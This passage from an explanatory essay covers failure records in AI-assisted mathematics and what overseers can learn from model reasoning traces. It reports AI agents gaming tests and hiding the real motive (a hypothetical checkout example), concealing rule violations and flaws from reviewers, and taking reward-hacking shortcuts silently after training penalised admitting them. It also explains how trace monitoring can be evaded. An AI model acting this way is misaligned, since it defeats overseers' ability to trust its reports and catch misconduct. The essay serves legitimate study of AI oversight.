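If the system had discarded the failed proof, Lackenby would have had nothing to repair. This is a good argument for keeping failures where an expert can see them, but it is one success, and other users found the system less helpful. The system also solved 48% of a set of very hard research-level problems, compared with 19% for its underlying model. That difference reflects every part of the system, including the literature search, the reviewing agents and the extra computation, and Zheng and colleagues don't report results with the failure records switched off.

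The geometer Helmut Hofer keeps, by hand, a file of corrections and working instructions that an AI system reads at the start of later sessions. He calls it a research profile in *The Mathematician Leads* (Hofer, 2026). He added one entry after a model used a symmetry to simplify a problem but overlooked that the symmetry acted on two parts of the problem at once. The entry instructs the model to write out what a symmetry does to every variable before using it. Each entry also notes the episode behind it and when to delete it.

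Hofer (2026) thinks that detailed notes on the mathematics help a model, including notes on failed approaches. The benefit of instructions about how to work is more doubtful. *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* reports small informal comparisons in which the model often explored a topic about as well without them. Hofer also cites an inconclusive study of 13 programmers, in which instructions pooled from everyone did better than personal ones, but not significantly better than no instructions. Hofer proposes comparing four conditions on new problems: no profile, a generic manual, the mathematician's own profile and somebody else's. Including somebody else's profile would show whether the personal part has any effect.

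Xie (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning Exploration*, suggests keeping the history of an investigation separate from the finished argument, so that tidying up the proof doesn't change the history. Xie also warns that a failed attempt doesn't prove a route impossible. Suppose A implies B, and B and C together imply D. A counterexample to C rules out this way of proving D, but another may exist. Recording only "tried to prove D, failed" would mislead the next reader. Xie gives one example, an investigation that produced a new theorem about tensors, but makes no comparison to show whether the record helped.

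Of these projects, only Liu's ran a controlled comparison of work with and without a record of failures, and that comparison was in machine learning.

### What it costs to keep everything

A record of a search is much longer than its result. Gandhi and colleagues limited their puzzles to four numbers partly because a search with five could run to 60,000 tokens. Hofer's profile had grown to about 12,000 words by October 2026, not counting the mathematical notes. In Liu's experiment, the model with the structured package used about 139,000 tokens on each question about failure. People would cope even less well with this much material. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag supports preserving failed proofs but expects a huge archive of them to be almost useless to human readers unless someone organizes it. When Sontag tried showing undergraduates why the obvious approaches fail, students complained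 in their evaluations that "the professor makes lots of mistakes".

A summary is shorter but brings back the original problem. Liu's system turns each session into brief factual entries, a format that removes hedges. In the work on the Grothendieck constant, the summaries left out the important part, which was a warning.

Privacy may be the bigger obstacle for people. An honest record of an unfinished project shows which areas a mathematician hopes to connect and where the difficulty lies, so a competitor could use it before the mathematician has a theorem to publish. Hofer wants profiles to stay private by default and doesn't want universities to demand them or use them to judge staff. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet built detailed controls over who can see the history of failures.

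Records also change when the people writing them expect to be judged. Inventing dead ends is no harder than writing a hypothesis after the results are in. Liu's proposed review process would tell reviewers whether a submission contains any dead ends, as a sign that the history is genuine, but an author who knows this can make up a few that look respectable. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that an AI agent that can't fix a flawed argument sometimes keeps revising it until the reviewing agents no longer notice the flaw. Keeping the raw session logs would make both practices easier to catch, but those logs are also the longest and most revealing records.

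## What an overseer can infer from a trace

An overseer is the person or program that decides whether to accept a model's work or let it continue. Overseers read traces for several purposes, and a trace that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

### Three uses of a trace

Sometimes an overseer only wants to know whether a conclusion holds. A sound justification is enough for this, however it was found. For example, a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven, would be enough even without a record of its discovery.

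An overseer may also want to predict what the model will do on other tasks, which depends on how it reached this answer. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school maths questions of some type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. Their solutions could be identical, but the models would probably perform differently on an unfamiliar problem. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate a trace's faithfulness as well as its validity.

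Finally, an overseer may be looking for an undisclosed motive, a reason the model acted on but left out of its answer. Finding one also requires information about the process that produced the answer. A good justification can even make the motive harder to find, because a reviewer who finds that every stated reason is true will probably stop looking.

### A faster checkout

A hypothetical online shop has a slow checkout page. For every order, the shop's software fetches the current exchange rate from an outside service, which takes 0.2 seconds. A developer asks a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs) to speed up the checkout, and tells it that a test will place 100 orders and time them.

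The agent changes the software to store each exchange rate for an hour. It explains that rates barely move in that time, so repeated lookups are unnecessary. The explanation is correct, and the test now spends 0.2 seconds on lookups instead of 20.

The explanation leaves out why the agent chose this change. The agent had opened the test file and seen that all 100 orders use the same currency. Real customers pay in thirty currencies at all hours, so a stored exchange rate seldom helps them. Most of their waiting comes from a slow stock check, which the agent noticed but left alone because the test doesn't run it.

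If the developer only wants to know whether the new code works, the omission doesn't matter, because they can read the change and confirm that it does what the agent says.

Predicting the agent's next change is harder. An agent that had overlooked the stock check could have written the same code with the same explanation, and it would behave differently on a task with a badly designed test. Without a trace, the developer could still learn something by running the agent again with a test that uses 100 currencies. But the trace is the only place where the developer might find a sentence such as "the test uses one currency, so storing the rate will make it almost instant".

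Real traces sometimes contain sentences that reveal misbehavior. In March 2025, OpenAI described coding agents that had to pass automatic tests. Another model read their traces, actions and outputs, and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that broke an explicit rule, although it had recognized in its trace both the rule and the acceptable alternative of refusing. It hid the violation from the user behind plausible justifications and discussed the concealment in its trace. This was a single agent built from a tutorial, so the case doesn't show how often models do this.

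### What the four views imply

An overseer can check a conclusion in much the same way whichever of the four views about models and search is right. Even if every trace is a justification written after the model reached its conclusion, a valid derivation still shows that the conclusion follows from its premises.

How a model learned to search matters when an overseer uses its trace to predict its behavior or find its motives. If DeepSeek is right that models learn to search from trial and reward, a trace should contain work that helped the model get rewarded answers, including work that nobody would put in a paper. This view is the most encouraging for an overseer, but only if the reward does not depend on the trace's content. Even then, the reward does not require the trace to be complete or readable.

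According to Xiang and colleagues, a model that has learned mostly from finished solutions will tend to write traces with few failed attempts. From such traces, an overseer could see which methods the model uses but not when it gives up on one. Training on records of search might fix this, or it might only teach the model to sound as if it were searching.

A model trained by Ruan and colleagues' method may write plausible reasoning for its answer that isn't the reasoning it used. Thoughts that supply missing derivations are also unlikely to mention a wish to score well on a test.

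The most discouraging view for an overseer is that traces are justifications. Tests of early commitment suggest that this view best fits questions a model can answer without writing anything. Smooth writing doesn't help the overseer tell the cases apart, because wrong traces are nearly as coherent as right ones.

### The case for monitoring

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that reading traces gives overseers an unusual but fragile opportunity. Its authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper gives two reasons why traces can be informative.

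An overseer can learn from a trace partly because models need to write things down to solve hard problems. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, information for each token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can return to a lower one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace at some point. Models also learn from human text to use words in roughly their ordinary senses, so people can usually understand what models write.

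Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst things a model could do, such as sabotage or secretly copying itself to another computer, would need this kind of extended planning. If so, the model would have to write down at least part of the plan.

The other reason is that models often write out reasoning they could have done internally, and researchers have caught them writing "Let's hack" before cheating. This habit is less dependable, because a model could drop it without losing the ability to cheat.

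Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning to do a task, it could write only the harmless steps and do the incriminating ones internally. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety". An openly stated plan to cheat is good evidence of a problem, much stronger than the evidence a clean trace gives that there is none.

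OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is the broadest test of the idea so far, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model used a hint or cheated. This is a more modest goal than faithfulness, because a trace can be wrong about when the model settled on an answer and still let a monitor predict that the model will cheat.

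In almost every setting, a monitor that read traces did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that thought for longer could roughly match a larger one that thought briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more compute.

Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The argument about necessity may explain this, since agreeing with someone doesn't require a long calculation.

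Asking models about their behaviour afterwards also helped the monitor. This helped more when the monitor could read the reasoning a model wrote before answering a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" than when it could read only the answer. An overseer who asks a model to explain itself and reads only the reply may therefore miss information in the reasoning before it.

### Ways to lose the signal

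Korbak and colleagues listed several ways in which traces could become less informative, and there is now some evidence on each.

More reinforcement learning might make traces less readable. OpenAI saw no meaningful decline over two large training runs, but it cautions that these can't rule out a decline at greater scale.

New designs could let models do more reasoning without writing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. If a model can repeat internal steps many times before writing a word, the argument from necessity applies to fewer tasks.

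Models might also learn to disguise their traces deliberately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that 13 reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their traces at most 15.4% of the time. But Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its traces much better, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet.

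The remaining danger is training that shapes the trace, either directly or through pressure on the final answer. Google has published a clear example of the direct kind.

### Google's mistaken penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 13, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

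Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, states that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

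These percentages have different bases, so a worked example helps. Suppose that 10% of solutions took a shortcut at the start (an invented figure), and that the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that take a shortcut | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Solutions that take one and mention it | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Solutions that take one silently | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Chance of a shortcut when the trace mentions none | 1.2% | 5.0% |

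An overseer who counted only admitted shortcuts would see a slight drop while the actual number rose. A trace that admitted no shortcut would also become about four times as likely to hide one. An overseer who counted hacking-related words would see a larger drop, because a model can mention a shortcut in fewer words.

Another possible explanation is that, with practice, a model might take shortcuts so routinely that it no longer needs to write about them. Google's comparison makes this less likely, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the traces were hidden from whatever assigned the reward. Still, the affected run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs.

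Other companies have made similar mistakes. In some of OpenAI's training runs, the models that scored attempts could see the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm. (CoT is chain of thought, and RL is reinforcement learning.) Seeing the traces had no easily measured effect on the scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant. The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised.

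The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the scorer lowered its score each time. The affected scorer handled 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models, so this would be 15 attempts in a million. Training might remove those mentions without changing the overall monitorability score. The reviewer gave about a 3% chance that training had suppressed mentions of this or something similarly worrying. That is unlikely, but an overseer looking for hidden motives would want to see these statements most.

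### How an audience changes a record

People also write differently when someone will judge the result. A scientist may record a failed experiment in a notebook but leave it out of the paper because reviewers might object. The Google result looks similar, since penalising admissions reduced them without stopping the behaviour.

The mechanisms are different, though. The scientist knows that reviewers exist, guesses what they will dislike and decides what to omit. The model in Google's run didn't need to know that anything was reading its trace, or to intend to deceive. An attempt that took a shortcut and discussed it scored worse than one that took the same shortcut without mentioning it, so training made unmentioned shortcuts more likely.

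A closer comparison is with journals that reject negative results. Even if every author reported honestly, the published literature would make research look far more successful than it is, because the journals selected what readers see. The comparison is imperfect because rejected authors still have their notebooks, whereas an overseer may have no fuller written record than the trace once training has changed what the model writes there.

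Training pressure on a model's final output can also change its reasoning trace. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes simple experiments in which a model was penalized for mentioning a certain form of cheating in its final output. The model also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, although the penalty did not apply there.

A model's traces may become unfaithful even if no one reads them. Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. One run included a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, and that model's traces didn't match its cheating. Without the penalty, the traces were faithful. The penalty may have discouraged sentences about cheating, because the reference copy would seldom write them. The comparison covers only two runs, so the effect still needs to be confirmed.

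Models can also take an audience into account while they reason. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's thinking about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario it has been given. The company found that metagaming had increased, and warns that it may not always remain visible in the trace.

If companies show traces to users, more readers could spot more problems. But users could also complain about what they read, and a company that responded by training its traces to look better would make them less useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation about whether companies should show traces to users.

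### Discoveries without their failures

Published AI discoveries raise the same issue on a larger scale. A mathematical result from a model is usually published as a finished proof, without the attempts that led to it, as most of OpenAI's 372 results were.

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that such reports can't support scientific claims about a model's ability to reason. Readers can't tell how much the people involved contributed through their prompts unless they see the transcript, and they may overestimate the model if the failed attempts are left out. For any discovery credited to AI, Mossel wants public access to the training code, searchable training data, the model and the full record of prompts and responses.

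If an overseer can reliably check a proof, the theorem doesn't need a history. A valid proof stands even if the model failed at a thousand other problems first. But a proof assistant can't settle whether a proposed crystal structure is stable or meaningfully different from known ones. Mossel mentions an AI system whose developers reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, many of which experts later judged to be unstable or trivial variations on known ones.

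A valid proof is weak evidence of how reliable a system is. A model that solves a problem once in every thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand tries, and the published proof would look the same if the model had succeeded every time. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, roughly one for every eleven problems. That rate changes what a reader should expect from the model on the next problem, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid.

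Only the session reports show how much redirection the system needed to reach the new bound on the Grothendieck constant, though the bound would be just as true without them.

Most claims can be assessed without everything on Mossel's full list. None of the major commercial models has public training data. Other researchers can test a released model by giving it new problems, but for an unreleased model the company's record is the only evidence. Searchable training data would help show whether a model had borrowed ideas without credit, though it is unlikely to contain a complete solution to a famous open problem that nobody had noticed.

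A shorter record would be enough to answer many of the questions about ability. It would list the problems the company chose, how many attempts the model made at each, and what people told the model as it worked. The company could publish the list of problems before starting, as psychologists do with their plans in registered reports, so that it couldn't quietly drop the failures. It could also save the raw traces for outside researchers while keeping them away from anything that assigns rewards.
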